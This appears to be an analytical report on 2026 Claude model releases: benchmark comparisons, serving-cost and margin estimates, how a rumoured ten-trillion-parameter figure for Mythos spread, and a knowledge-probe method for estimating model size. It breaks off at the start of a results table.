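The overall lead lasted just over six weeks. On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which scored 61 on the revised index against 60 for Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis treats as a tie. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, called Opus 5 better than Fable 5 at many tasks. Fable 5 kept an advantage in factual knowledge. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws in software but far behind at turning them into working attacks.

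Fable 5.1 restored a small lead on 1 September, scoring 66 points to Opus 5's 63. Artificial Analysis could not clearly separate the two models on the index's two tests of professional work.

Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. In *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) noted that it outperformed flagship models that were only a few weeks old and cost less than they did.

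Anthropic's claim about "most work" turned out to be an understatement. Alongside the 5.2 models in November, the company published a table comparing Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on 15 rows of results, nine of which are shown below.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3% | 62.3% | 69.9% |
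| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 31.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| AA-Briefcase, written criteria | 61.5% | 61.2% | 66.1% |
| AA-Briefcase, head-to-head rating | 1669 | 1800 | 1785 |

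Opus 5.5 beats the 5.1 models on 14 of the 15 lines. The exception is the AA-Briefcase score for meeting written criteria, where Fable 5.1 leads by 0.3 points. The 5.2 models beat Opus 5.5 on every line except AA-Briefcase's head-to-head Elo rating. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 15 points on that rating, which means it would win about 52 percent of direct comparisons.

Anthropic compared the restricted Mythos models with a version of Opus 5.5 without safeguards on three of the lines, two for cybersecurity and one for protein design, and most customers can't buy either. On the other 12 lines, Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on 11 and Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on 11, so the ranking is the same for ordinary customers.

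Anthropic selected the tests, and most of the scores come from each model's highest effort setting, where Fable 5.2 costs the most. But the company had little to gain from showing Fable 5.1 losing to a model that costs 40 percent as much, so that half of the comparison is fairly credible. The Artificial Analysis figures independently support the other half, with Fable 5.2 outscoring Opus 5.5 even at high effort.

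Fable 5.2's advantage over Opus 5.5 also varies widely by task. Fable nearly doubles Opus's score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance jobs, but adds only about two points on OSWorld. Fable costs twice as much per token, so there is good reason to pay for it only on some jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday programming and office work. Franzen describes an arrangement in which a cheaper model does the job and consults Fable only when it gets stuck.

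From 22 September to 9 November, customers who chose Fable 5.1 because it was in the higher tier paid 2.5 times the Opus price for a model that was usually worse. The new tier has led Opus just after an update, then lost much or all of its lead at the next Opus release. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of its strength in cybersecurity, but the tier lost its lead there too. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on the attack test CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was also the first Opus model that Anthropic launched with safeguards similar to Fable's.

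## What a larger model costs to run

Anthropic bills customers by the token but pays for computing by the hour, so the cost of serving a token is the chip time it uses multiplied by the chip's hourly price. Model size affects this cost because more active parameters require more arithmetic per token and more total parameters take up more memory. Arithmetic matters most when the model processes input, and memory matters most when it generates output.

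### Reading input

To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, or two operations per parameter. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters therefore performs about 2.6 trillion operations per token.

The chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply them. When the input is a long document, the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens, so most of the time goes to arithmetic. The chip does arithmetic only for the experts each token is sent to, so total parameters barely affect the cost of processing input.

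### Writing output

A model writes only a few tokens in each pass, but its parameters must be read from memory every time. Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, can perform 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, while its memory delivers only 8 trillion bytes a second, so the chip could do 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a parameter occupies one byte and only one token needs it, the chip does two operations and is then idle until more data arrives.

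Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once. Each pass fetches the parameters once and uses them to extend every user's reply. In a mixture of experts, however, different users' tokens go to different experts. Suppose that each token uses an eighth of the experts, picked at random, and that 87 users share a pass. The chance that nobody needs a particular expert is (7/8)^87, or about 1 in 110,000. Nearly every pass therefore reads all the parameters, so the total number affects the cost of output even though each token uses only some of them.

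Each user also takes up memory that nobody else can share. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation, and in the simplest designs the model reads all of it on every pass. An output token therefore costs more to produce at the end of a long conversation than in a short one, although Anthropic charges the same for both.

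Parameters and caches share the same memory, so the more room the parameters take, the fewer users fit alongside them and the larger each user's share of the cost. At one byte each, ten trillion parameters occupy 10 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips has about 0.64 terabytes, so the parameters alone would fill sixteen servers. A GB300 rack, which connects 72 chips closely enough to work as one machine, has about 21 terabytes.

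### Costing a ten-trillion-parameter model

One outside estimate for Mythos 5 assumes a mixture of experts with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters, running on GB300 racks. Its other main assumptions are:

- Each parameter occupies one byte.
- A chip costs $3.30 an hour, roughly the price of a multi-year rental in late 2025.
- Reading input achieves 60 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, and writing output achieves 70 percent of its peak memory speed.
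- The key-value cache takes 230 kilobytes per token, and the average request is 500,000 tokens long.
- Each pass yields three tokens, because the model guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the ones that turn out to be right.

Processing a million input tokens takes 2.6 × 10^18 operations. A chip running at 60 percent of its peak speed performs 3 × 10^15 operations a second, so the work takes one chip about 870 seconds. That is 0.24 chip-hours, which costs $0.79.

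The output calculation has more steps:

1. The parameters fill 10 terabytes of the rack, which leaves roughly another 10 for caches.
2. An average request needs 500,000 × 230 kilobytes, or 115 gigabytes, so about 87 requests fit at once.
3. On each pass, a request accounts for reading its own 115 gigabytes of cache plus an 87th of the parameters, which is also about 115 gigabytes. The total is 230 gigabytes.
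4. A million output tokens take about 333,000 passes, which together read 76.7 million gigabytes.
5. At 70 percent of peak, a chip reads 5,600 gigabytes a second, so the work takes 3.8 chip-hours and costs about $12.5.

A pass takes about a twentieth of a second, so each user receives nearly 60 tokens a second.

By this estimate, an output token costs 16 times as much to serve as an input token, while Anthropic charges five times as much. At Fable 5's launch price of $10/$50, the gross margin, meaning the share of the price left after the serving cost, would be 92 percent on input and 75 percent on output. Anthropic would therefore earn a higher margin on customers who send more text than they receive.

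The overall margin depends on the mix of tokens. The estimate assumes that 98 percent are input, that 80 to 95 percent of this input is cached, meaning the model has already processed it, and that rereading cached text costs Anthropic nothing. The 98 percent figure is realistic, since OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, has recorded about 98.8 percent input for Fable 5 on a typical day. A million tokens with 80 percent of the input cached would break down as follows.

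| Kind of token | Number | Customer pays | Serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 196,000 | $1.96 | $0.16 |
| Cached input | 784,000 | $0.78 | $0.00 |
| Output | 20,000 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | $3.74 | $0.41 |

The margin is 89 percent. With 95 percent of the input cached, the customer pays $2.42, the serving cost is $0.29 and the margin is 88 percent. Both margins are slightly too high, because storing and moving cached text costs something, and they apply only to the launch price. If the serving cost stayed the same, the margin at November's prices would be between 79 and 84 percent.

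### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Fable 5's launch prices. Costs are per million tokens.

| Change | Input cost | Output cost | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.79 | $12.5 | 88–89% |
| Active parameters halve to 650 billion | $0.40 | $8.9 | 92–93% |
| Active parameters double to 2.6 trillion | $1.59 | $17.8 | 82% |
| Total parameters halve to 5 trillion | $0.79 | $8.4 | 91% |
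| Average request is 100,000 tokens | $0.79 | $2.5 | 95–96% |
| Each pass yields one token | $0.79 | $37.7 | 67–76% |
| Chips cost three times as much | $2.38 | $37.7 | 64–67% |

Halving the active parameters halves the cost of input but reduces the cost of output by only about 30 percent, because the estimate assumes that the cache per token grows with the square root of active parameters. That rule is a guess, and real models differ widely. The cache per token is twice the size the rule gives for Meta's Llama 3 405B, and a tenth of the size it gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

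Anthropic publishes neither request length nor tokens per pass, and both affect the cost of output more than either parameter count does. The estimate also assumes the chips are busy every hour Anthropic pays for. If they were busy 60 percent of the time, the margin would fall to about 80 percent.

The figure of ten trillion parameters is an input to this calculation, so the result is not evidence that Mythos 5 has that many. The same method gives a believable margin for a model with half as many total parameters, or with twice as many active ones. Even knowing Anthropic's exact margin on Fable 5 would leave a wide range of possible sizes.

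### A guess about training

The assumed size comes from a guess about training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. In December 2024 Anthropic said that Rainier, a planned group of data centres, would provide five times the computing power used to train its leading models. If the plan then was for about 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, Rainier would match some 250,000 H100s, and a fifth of that is 50,000. The estimate uses 50,000 as the figure for Opus 4. The figure for Mythos 5 is a guess of four times as much, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s drawing 300 megawatts in late 2025.

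The estimate converts compute into model size using a common rule for using training compute well. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the amount of training text, and the best results come from increasing both together. Parameters then grow with the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the parameters. This takes the estimate from an assumed 650 billion active parameters for Opus 4 to 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5. The ten-trillion total also assumes that each token uses about an eighth of the model.

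Any of these steps could be wrong. When Anthropic made the Rainier statement, Opus 3 was the newest Opus it had released, so "leading models" may not have included Opus 4. Anthropic could also have trained a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which would cost more to train but less to serve.

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If these are annual figures and the guess of 300 megawatts for the training run is right, the computing would cost $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, or around $1 billion for a three-month run. Anthropic pays this upfront, regardless of how many tokens it later sells. It is not part of the serving cost, but Anthropic has to recover it from the margin on token sales.

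### Estimates of Anthropic's margins

SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and AI to investors, has published the most detailed outside estimates of Anthropic's margins. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reported in May that the gross margin on Anthropic's serving infrastructure had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent since the start of the year. By July, the firm's analysts put the margin on API sales at 85 percent or more, according to the newsletter Fireside Alpha's (2026) summary of their discussion.

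Margins grew even though Anthropic had cut the Opus price by two-thirds, because the cost of producing tokens fell faster. SemiAnalysis measured the effect of better software alone on one model, DeepSeek R1, and found that output rose from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second per chip. It also found that a well-tuned GB300 rack produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 setup, while each GB300 chip cost only about 70 percent more to own and run. These figures imply that the cost per token fell by a factor of ten between the two generations of hardware.

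The typical customer also pays far less per token than the output price. Nishball and colleagues found that their programming agents read about 300 tokens for every one they wrote, with over 90 percent of the input cached. They put the average price of Opus 4.7 for such work at $0.99 per million tokens, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output. With that ratio and 90 percent of the input cached, the ten-trillion-parameter calculation gives a margin of about 94 percent on Fable 5, because so little of the work is expensive output.

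Patel's figures for electricity use give a similar result. He estimates Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt, which implies a margin of 70 to 80 percent at his computing costs. The ten-trillion-parameter calculation takes some of its hardware figures from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so this agreement is weaker support than a fully independent estimate would provide.

These estimates can be checked against the spending reported in Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October before its planned stock market listing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that includes figures from the November amendment, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion. If all this computing had served customers, the margin would have been 42 percent. But the expense also covers other work, such as developing new models, so Sacra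 warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

An 85 percent API margin is compatible with these accounts. Customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that margin, serving them would have cost about $3.9 billion, a fifth of the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure. Subscribers, free users, research and training would have used the rest. At a 70 percent margin, the share would be about two-fifths, which is also plausible, so the accounts do not show which estimate is closer.

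Sacra's figures count against a much lower estimate of Anthropic's gross margin. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) put the company-wide margin at about 44 percent in the second quarter, which implies direct costs of about 56 percent of revenue. By Sacra's figures, all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, including training, came to only 48 percent of revenue that quarter. PitchBook's figure could be right only if Anthropic had large direct costs besides computing.

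SemiAnalysis's forecast of Anthropic's profit was more accurate. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) estimated the company's finances product by product in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. Anthropic then reported an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion for the third quarter, a margin of 15 percent. This measure excludes stock pay and some charitable contributions. With them included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. The headline of Palazzolo's newsletter on the prospectus, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, also gives 85 percent but doesn't specify which margin.

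After serving costs, Anthropic very probably keeps well over half of what API customers pay. But these figures cover all its models, and most of its sales come from other tiers or from mixtures of tiers. On Mythos itself, Nishball and colleagues wrote only that the margin at $25/$125 was higher than on regular Opus.

### Was the model "very expensive" to serve?

The leaked draft's warning is hard to reconcile with a margin near 90 percent. The outside estimate also puts the cost of serving Opus 4.8 at $0.57/$9.0, assuming 3 trillion total and 650 billion active parameters on Trainium 2 chips. By that estimate, Mythos 5 would cost only about 1.4 times as much per token to serve. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times the Opus price. If Mythos Preview cost 1.4 times as much to serve as Opus, a price of about $7/$35 would have given it the same percentage margin.

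One explanation is that the estimate is wrong and Mythos Preview was much larger. But the model could have been very expensive to run in March and much cheaper by June without changing size. A rack of Trainium 2 chips has about 6 terabytes of memory, too little for ten trillion parameters at one byte each. If Anthropic did not yet have enough newer racks, it would have had to spread the model across several older ones. Given the difference SemiAnalysis measured between hardware generations, this could have multiplied the cost per token.

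When chips are short, running Mythos also costs Anthropic the Opus sales that those chips could have served, which can be worth several times the chips' rent. Anthropic would then have a reason to price Mythos high enough to limit demand. Nishball and colleagues argued in May that no leading AI company had enough computing capacity to serve the whole market, so each could charge according to the value of the work. They wrote that SemiAnalysis, which was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, would gladly have paid $150/$750 for a faster Mythos.

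Anthropic attributed the fall in its adjusted operating margin, from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. If all of that spending fell in the third quarter, it made up half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure expense. The estimate uses a long-term contract price of $3.30 per chip-hour, so some of Anthropic's tokens probably cost considerably more to serve than estimated.

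The company has since committed to far more computing. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion by the November amendment, with $69.8 billion due within a year, and Anthropic expects about half the total to come due before 2031. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in the original filing and expected the company to need more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic could instead have more computing than it needs. Customers can leave at any time, but the payments are fixed, so a slowdown would leave Anthropic paying for idle chips and raise its cost per token.

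The model's size is therefore probably only part of the reason for the April price, which also reflected scarce chips, strong demand and the need to pay for training. A fivefold difference in price does not mean the model has five times as many active parameters.

### Who got Fable 5 when capacity was short

Anthropic's treatment of subscribers in June was the clearest public sign that capacity limited the new tier. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token got full access immediately. Subscribers on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans would have Fable at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they would need usage credits, charged on top of the subscription. Anthropic said it would extend this period if capacity allowed, and aimed to make Fable a standard part of subscriptions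 once it had enough capacity.

Subscribers were the obvious group to limit, because they pay a flat fee however much they use. The SemiAnalysis team calculated that a $200 monthly plan gave access to about $8,000 of usage at API prices, according to Fireside Alpha. At an 85 percent margin, someone who used the full allowance would cost Anthropic about $1,200 a month. The team estimated that the top Anthropic and OpenAI plans break even when a subscriber uses between 5.7 and 10 percent of the allowance. Most subscribers may use less than that, but a popular new model at twice the Opus price would raise the cost of serving the heaviest users.

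The planned cutoff did not take effect as announced. Noqta (2026) reports that Fable went offline on 12 June under the export-control order and returned on 1 July, with subscribers allowed to use up to half their weekly limits on it until 7 July. Anthropic then extended that deadline more than once. By 12 July it had moved the deadline to 19 July and was keeping Claude Code's weekly limits 50 percent higher until the same date, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

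A few days later Anthropic made Fable permanent on its more expensive plans. From 20 July all Max and Team Premium subscribers could use it for up to half their limits, while Pro and Team Standard users got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for usage. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. He wondered whether the company would have to take chips from training to serve Fable.

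Willison's explanation is convincing because Anthropic had originally planned to wait for capacity, and OpenAI's release gave it a strong reason not to. More chips may also have arrived in July. The $5 billion of short-term compute suggests Anthropic was buying extra capacity at high prices around that time, though its accounts don't connect the purchase to Fable.

The July arrangement now covers later models too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are all standard on Max, Ultra and premium seats for up to half the weekly limits, which they use up faster than other Claude models do. Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, still need usage credits for Fable, apart from a temporary offer after the launch of 5.2.

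## How the ten-trillion-parameter claim spread

By 28 March 2026, two days after news of the leak, the technology site Geeky Gadgets had published an article about a "newly unveiled" Anthropic model called Claude Mythos 5 with ten trillion parameters. Anthropic had confirmed that it was testing a new model but had not given its size or used that name. It announced the model on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview and released nothing named Mythos 5 until 9 June.

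AInauten News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026), a digest entry dated 28 March, quickly cast doubt on the article, noting that no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic supported its claims. The entry went too far in denying that Anthropic had made any public statement about such a model, since the company had acknowledged the leaked one two days earlier. But it was right that Anthropic had not backed the ten-trillion figure, and the company has still not published a parameter count.

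### A YouTube video

Geeky Gadgets credits only one source, the AI news YouTube channel WorldofAI. The article covers nine topics, from Mythos to a dispute over the coding tool Cursor, in the same order as the chapters of a WorldofAI video. Less than two and a half minutes of that video are about Mythos.

*Claude Mythos Leak Signals 10T Param Frontier*, an AI-written summary of the video, also contains the ten-trillion figure. It shares two misspellings with Geeky Gadgets: "Capabara" for Capybara, and "Boxrol" for Voxtral, a speech program from the French company Mistral. The video's written description spells both names correctly. Transcription software often makes such mistakes, so both texts probably derive from what the presenter said aloud.

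It is unclear where the presenter got the number. The description's only link for Mythos is to an archived copy of the leaked draft. *Claude Mythos* (NeoAI, 2026), a detailed summary dated 28 March, cites the same copy but gives no parameter count and has no "5" after the name. *What Is Claude Mythos?*, Dora's April article on WaveSpeed's site, reports that "Claude Mythos 5" appears neither in the leaked documents nor in any statement by Anthropic. The number may have been a rumour or the presenter's own guess.

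Geeky Gadgets also wrongly presents "Capabara" as a second, mid-tier model between Opus and Mythos. According to both NeoAI and Dora, the leak contained two versions of one blog post, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara. The Capybara version still had a subtitle announcing Claude Mythos, so there was one model and Anthropic was apparently still choosing its name. AI Prompt Packs' *Claude Mythos 5* repeats both the invented model and the misspelling. Two writers are unlikely to have made both mistakes independently, but AI Prompt Packs could have taken them from the video, Geeky Gadgets or some other page.

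### From the video to the "leaked documents"

Around 29 March, the apparent source of the number changed to Anthropic itself. Smith's *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model* attributes the number to Anthropic's exposed files in its headline and text, although it also credits the WorldofAI video and carries the labels "AI-Generated" and "Single Source". Anyone who read only the headline would have thought the number came from a company document.

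Reliable Data Engineering's *Anthropic's 10-Trillion Parameter Model Just Leaked* (2026), published the same day, looks more careful. It separates what Anthropic had confirmed from what the press had reported from the draft, and puts the ten-trillion-parameter figure in the second group. It later says that the leak exposed "no architecture details", which contradicts its own account because a parameter count is an architecture detail.

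A likely explanation is that the article mixed up claims from the leaked draft with claims from coverage of it. It lists Geeky Gadgets as a source and says the leak described the model as excelling in "high-stakes applications", a phrase Geeky Gadgets had used in its own description of Mythos. The article's sentence on Operon, an Anthropic tool for biologists, also closely resembles the one in Geeky Gadgets.

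Reliable Data Engineering then argues that new abilities nobody trained for emerge at ten trillion parameters, and that this is why Anthropic spoke of a "step change". Anthropic did use that phrase, but did not connect it to a parameter count.

### An architecture, a price and a model ID

In April, two pages added technical details to the claim. AI Magicx's *Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for developers, describes the model as a mixture of experts that uses 800 billion to 1.2 trillion parameters per token. Patiño's *Claude Mythos 5*, an article for the online school Coderhouse, gives the same range and says Anthropic had confirmed the ten-trillion total. The table compares these two pages with the three earlier ones.

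| Page | Date in 2026 | Claim about ten trillion | Source given | Detail added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geeky Gadgets | By 28 March | Size of a "newly unveiled" model | WorldofAI video | A separate "Capabara" model |
| Smith | About 29 March | The leak revealed it | WorldofAI video | None |
| Reliable Data Engineering | 29 March | The leaked draft contained it | A list of outlets, including Geeky Gadgets | A theory linking size to the "step change" |
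| AI Magicx | April | First "publicly accessible" model of that size | None for the total; unnamed researchers for the active count | Active parameters, price, model ID, test scores |
| Patiño | Undated | "Confirmed by its creator" | None for the number; a Medium blog for other claims | Active parameters, an explanation of the "5" |

AI Magicx attributes the active parameter count to unnamed "independent researchers", who supposedly worked it out from the model's speed and computing needs. In April only Anthropic's staff and a selected group of organisations could use the model, so few people could have timed it. Speed would not have established the count, since it also depends on the hardware and on how many users' requests are processed together.

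The guide also describes groups of experts dedicated to cybersecurity, academic research and complex software engineering. According to NeoAI and Dora, the draft claimed much higher test scores than Opus 4.6 in the same three areas. The guide's description of the model's design apparently began as this claim about its performance.

Other details in the guide can be checked, and they are wrong:

- **Access.** AI Magicx offers the model to any API customer who commits to $100 a month, and to Pro subscribers at about 20 messages a day. Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing.
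- **Price.** The guide gives $30/$150 and calls this about twice the price of Opus 4.6, which it puts at $15/$75. Opus had not cost that much since the price cut of November 2025. Mythos Preview cost $25/$125. The guide also calls $30 fifteen times Sonnet's $3.
- **Test scores.** It gives Mythos 5 a score of 73.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, slightly behind a competitor. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview was 93.9 percent.

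The guide's model ID, "claude-mythos-5-20260315", follows Anthropic's real format of name, version and date, and sample code uses the ID to send requests. Code that looks like it works makes the page more convincing than a parameter count alone, though it adds no evidence about the model's size.

Patiño's article has similar problems. It dates the leak to the end of April, a month too late, and compares Mythos with "Claude 3.7 Opus", a model Anthropic never sold. It also explains the "5" as the fifth generation of Claude, which gave an official-sounding meaning to a name Anthropic had not yet used.

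Pages that mix good information with bad are harder to judge. AlgeriaTech correctly gives the 93.9 percent score and ends with a reading list that includes Anthropic, TechCrunch and the British government's AI testing institute. It also repeats the ten-trillion-parameter figure, the 800 billion to 1.2 trillion range and the claim about dedicated groups of experts. The reading list doesn't show which source supports which claim, so the unsupported numbers look as well sourced as the rest. AlgeriaTech also infers from the groups of experts that Anthropic sees diminishing returns in building larger general models.

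Some writers used the number to predict prices. Paramkusham (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 Review*, expected $50 to more than $100 per million input tokens, partly because of the "estimated 10T total parameters". The article is dated 8 April, one day after Anthropic announced a price of $25, half the low end of that forecast.

### Why the number looked confirmed

Most of these pages contain some truth. There was a leak, and Anthropic confirmed the model and called it a step change. PixelMind AI's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, for example, introduces "a 10-trillion-parameter model that the company calls a 'step change'". The "step change" quotation is real and easy to verify, and a reader who verifies it may assume that Anthropic also supplied the parameter count.

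PixelMind AI's source labels add to the confusion. The item with the "step change" lists Fortune as its source. A second item, which calls the model the first "publicly acknowledged" one of its size, lists "Anthropic / AI Analytics Diaries", the second of which is the Medium blog that Patiño cites. Someone who looked only at the labels would count Anthropic, Fortune and a specialist blog as three sources for the number. But the summaries by NeoAI and Dora, which both draw on Fortune's reporting, contain no parameter count.

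Some articles then treated the claim's repetition as evidence for it. In the week of 6 April, AI Daily Pulse (2026) called Mythos 5 the first "widely recognized" ten-trillion-parameter model. Paramkusham's headline presents the number as fact, but the article's question-and-answer section calls it an estimate based on "corroborated reports and leaked internal documents". Those reports corroborate one another only if they drew on independent sources.

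Several pages printing the same number are much stronger evidence if their sources are independent. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the number is right, a probability of about 5 percent, and a page is three times as likely to print the number if it is right as if it is wrong. Five pages with independent sources would multiply the odds by 3 five times, or by 243, to about 12 to 1, a probability of 92 percent. If four of the five simply repeated the first, the odds would rise only to 3 to 20, or 13 percent. If the first page would have printed ten trillion whether or not it was true, the probability would stay at about 5 percent however many copies appeared.

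Nobody can trace every link between these pages, but they agree on ten trillion parameters and disagree on other figures, which suggests that their writers had no independent information about the model. AI Magicx puts Opus 4.6 at about two trillion parameters, while Reliable Data Engineering and Paramkusham put it in the hundreds of billions. Their input prices for Mythos also differ. AI Magicx gives $30, Paramkusham gives $50 or more, and AlgeriaTech expects three to five times the Opus price, or $15 to $25.

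Corrections did little to slow the claim's spread, partly because their titles and headings repeated the number. AInauten News kept the original article's headline, so its sceptical entry looks like another report of a ten-trillion-parameter model in search results. Appalach AI's *Claude Mythos 5* explains that the number comes from speculation in secondary coverage and that Anthropic has not confirmed it. But its title refers to ten trillion parameters reaching "Main Street", and it tells small businesses in a later heading that they don't need "a 10T-parameter model".

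### The real Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5. Pages from March and April that had used that name by mistake now seemed to have had the right name early, and anyone searching for the new model could find them. Fortune (2026) strengthened the connection by noting, in its report on the June release, that it had first revealed the more powerful model in March after a leak. A reader could easily conclude that the "leaked Mythos 5" and the released Mythos 5 were the same model.

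Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models, possibly of different sizes. The leak concerned the model that became Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as an upgrade to it. Anthropic gave no parameter count in June either.

The matching name is weak evidence that anyone had inside information. Anthropic's newest models in March were version 4.6, so 5 was the obvious next guess. The summary of the WorldofAI video also mentions rumours of an Opus 5 and a Sonnet 5. An insider would more likely have known the name Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than two weeks later.

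The two models Anthropic launched in June do not match the two that Geeky Gadgets described. Geeky Gadgets described "Capabara" as a smaller model that needed fewer resources, whereas Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. AI Magicx's guide was also still wrong about price and access after the launch.

People now judge other companies' models against this number. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* reports that TikTok's Chinese owner was training a model with up to ten trillion parameters, which "could near the scale" of Mythos. That comparison assumes Mythos has about ten trillion parameters or more, which Anthropic has never said.

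## What outside measurements say about the model's size

Outsiders can estimate a model's size in two ways. One is to work back from its price, speed and hardware, but the serving-cost estimate that assumed ten trillion parameters gave believable margins for very different sizes. The other is to question the model and measure how many facts it has memorised. Storing more facts takes more parameters, regardless of the model's hardware or price.

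In 2026, two researchers published size estimates based on memory. Only one of them tested a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, and estimated its size at about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a very wide margin of error.

### A test of obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions, most of them about things few people have heard of. Bojie Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a start-up that makes an AI assistant.

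A model can work out the answer to a maths problem it has never seen, but to recall that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, it must have stored the date during training. Picking out one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information. Earlier research found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a single date takes up at least a few parameters.

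Ordinary benchmarks are poor guides to size because small models keep getting better at reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, open models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month. On Li's questions about obscure facts, the gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Recent models know about as many of these facts as older models of the same size.

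Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing ability. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. A question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, and one in the hardest asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada).

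Li used an AI model to write most of the easy questions. The model couldn't write questions about facts it hadn't learned, so Li took the hard ones from the public database Wikidata and from records of computer scientists' publications. For a question about a scientist, a full answer gives the person's field and one paper, system, institution or colleague, and a partial answer gets half credit. Li later removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name, leaving 1,311.

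A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. The final score is the average of the seven tier scores.

### From a score to a size

Li then compared the scores of 93 open models, whose parameter counts are public, with their sizes. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The best-fitting line is

*A* = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10(*N*)

where *A* is the score as a fraction and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. The line predicts a score of 56.0 percent for a model with 100 billion parameters, 71.9 percent for one trillion and 87.8 percent for ten trillion.

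The fit has an R² of 0.910, meaning size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores. Li estimates the size of a closed model by solving the formula for *N*. Fable 5 scored 80.5 percent, so log10(*N*) is (0.805 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3.54, which gives a size of about 3,500 billion parameters.

To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and estimated the missing model's size. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. Of all the estimates, 72 percent were within a factor of two of the actual size, and 90 percent were within a factor of 3.2.

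For mixture-of-experts models, the score follows total parameters (R² of 0.67) more closely than active ones (0.41). This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, including those idle for a given token. The estimate for Fable 5 is therefore best read as a total parameter count, and it can't be used to work out how many parameters the model uses per token.

### Fable 5 compared with Opus

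The table gives Li's results for some Claude models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the highest estimate among the closed models in the main ranking. Where Li tested a model with and without extended reasoning, the table uses the higher score.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|
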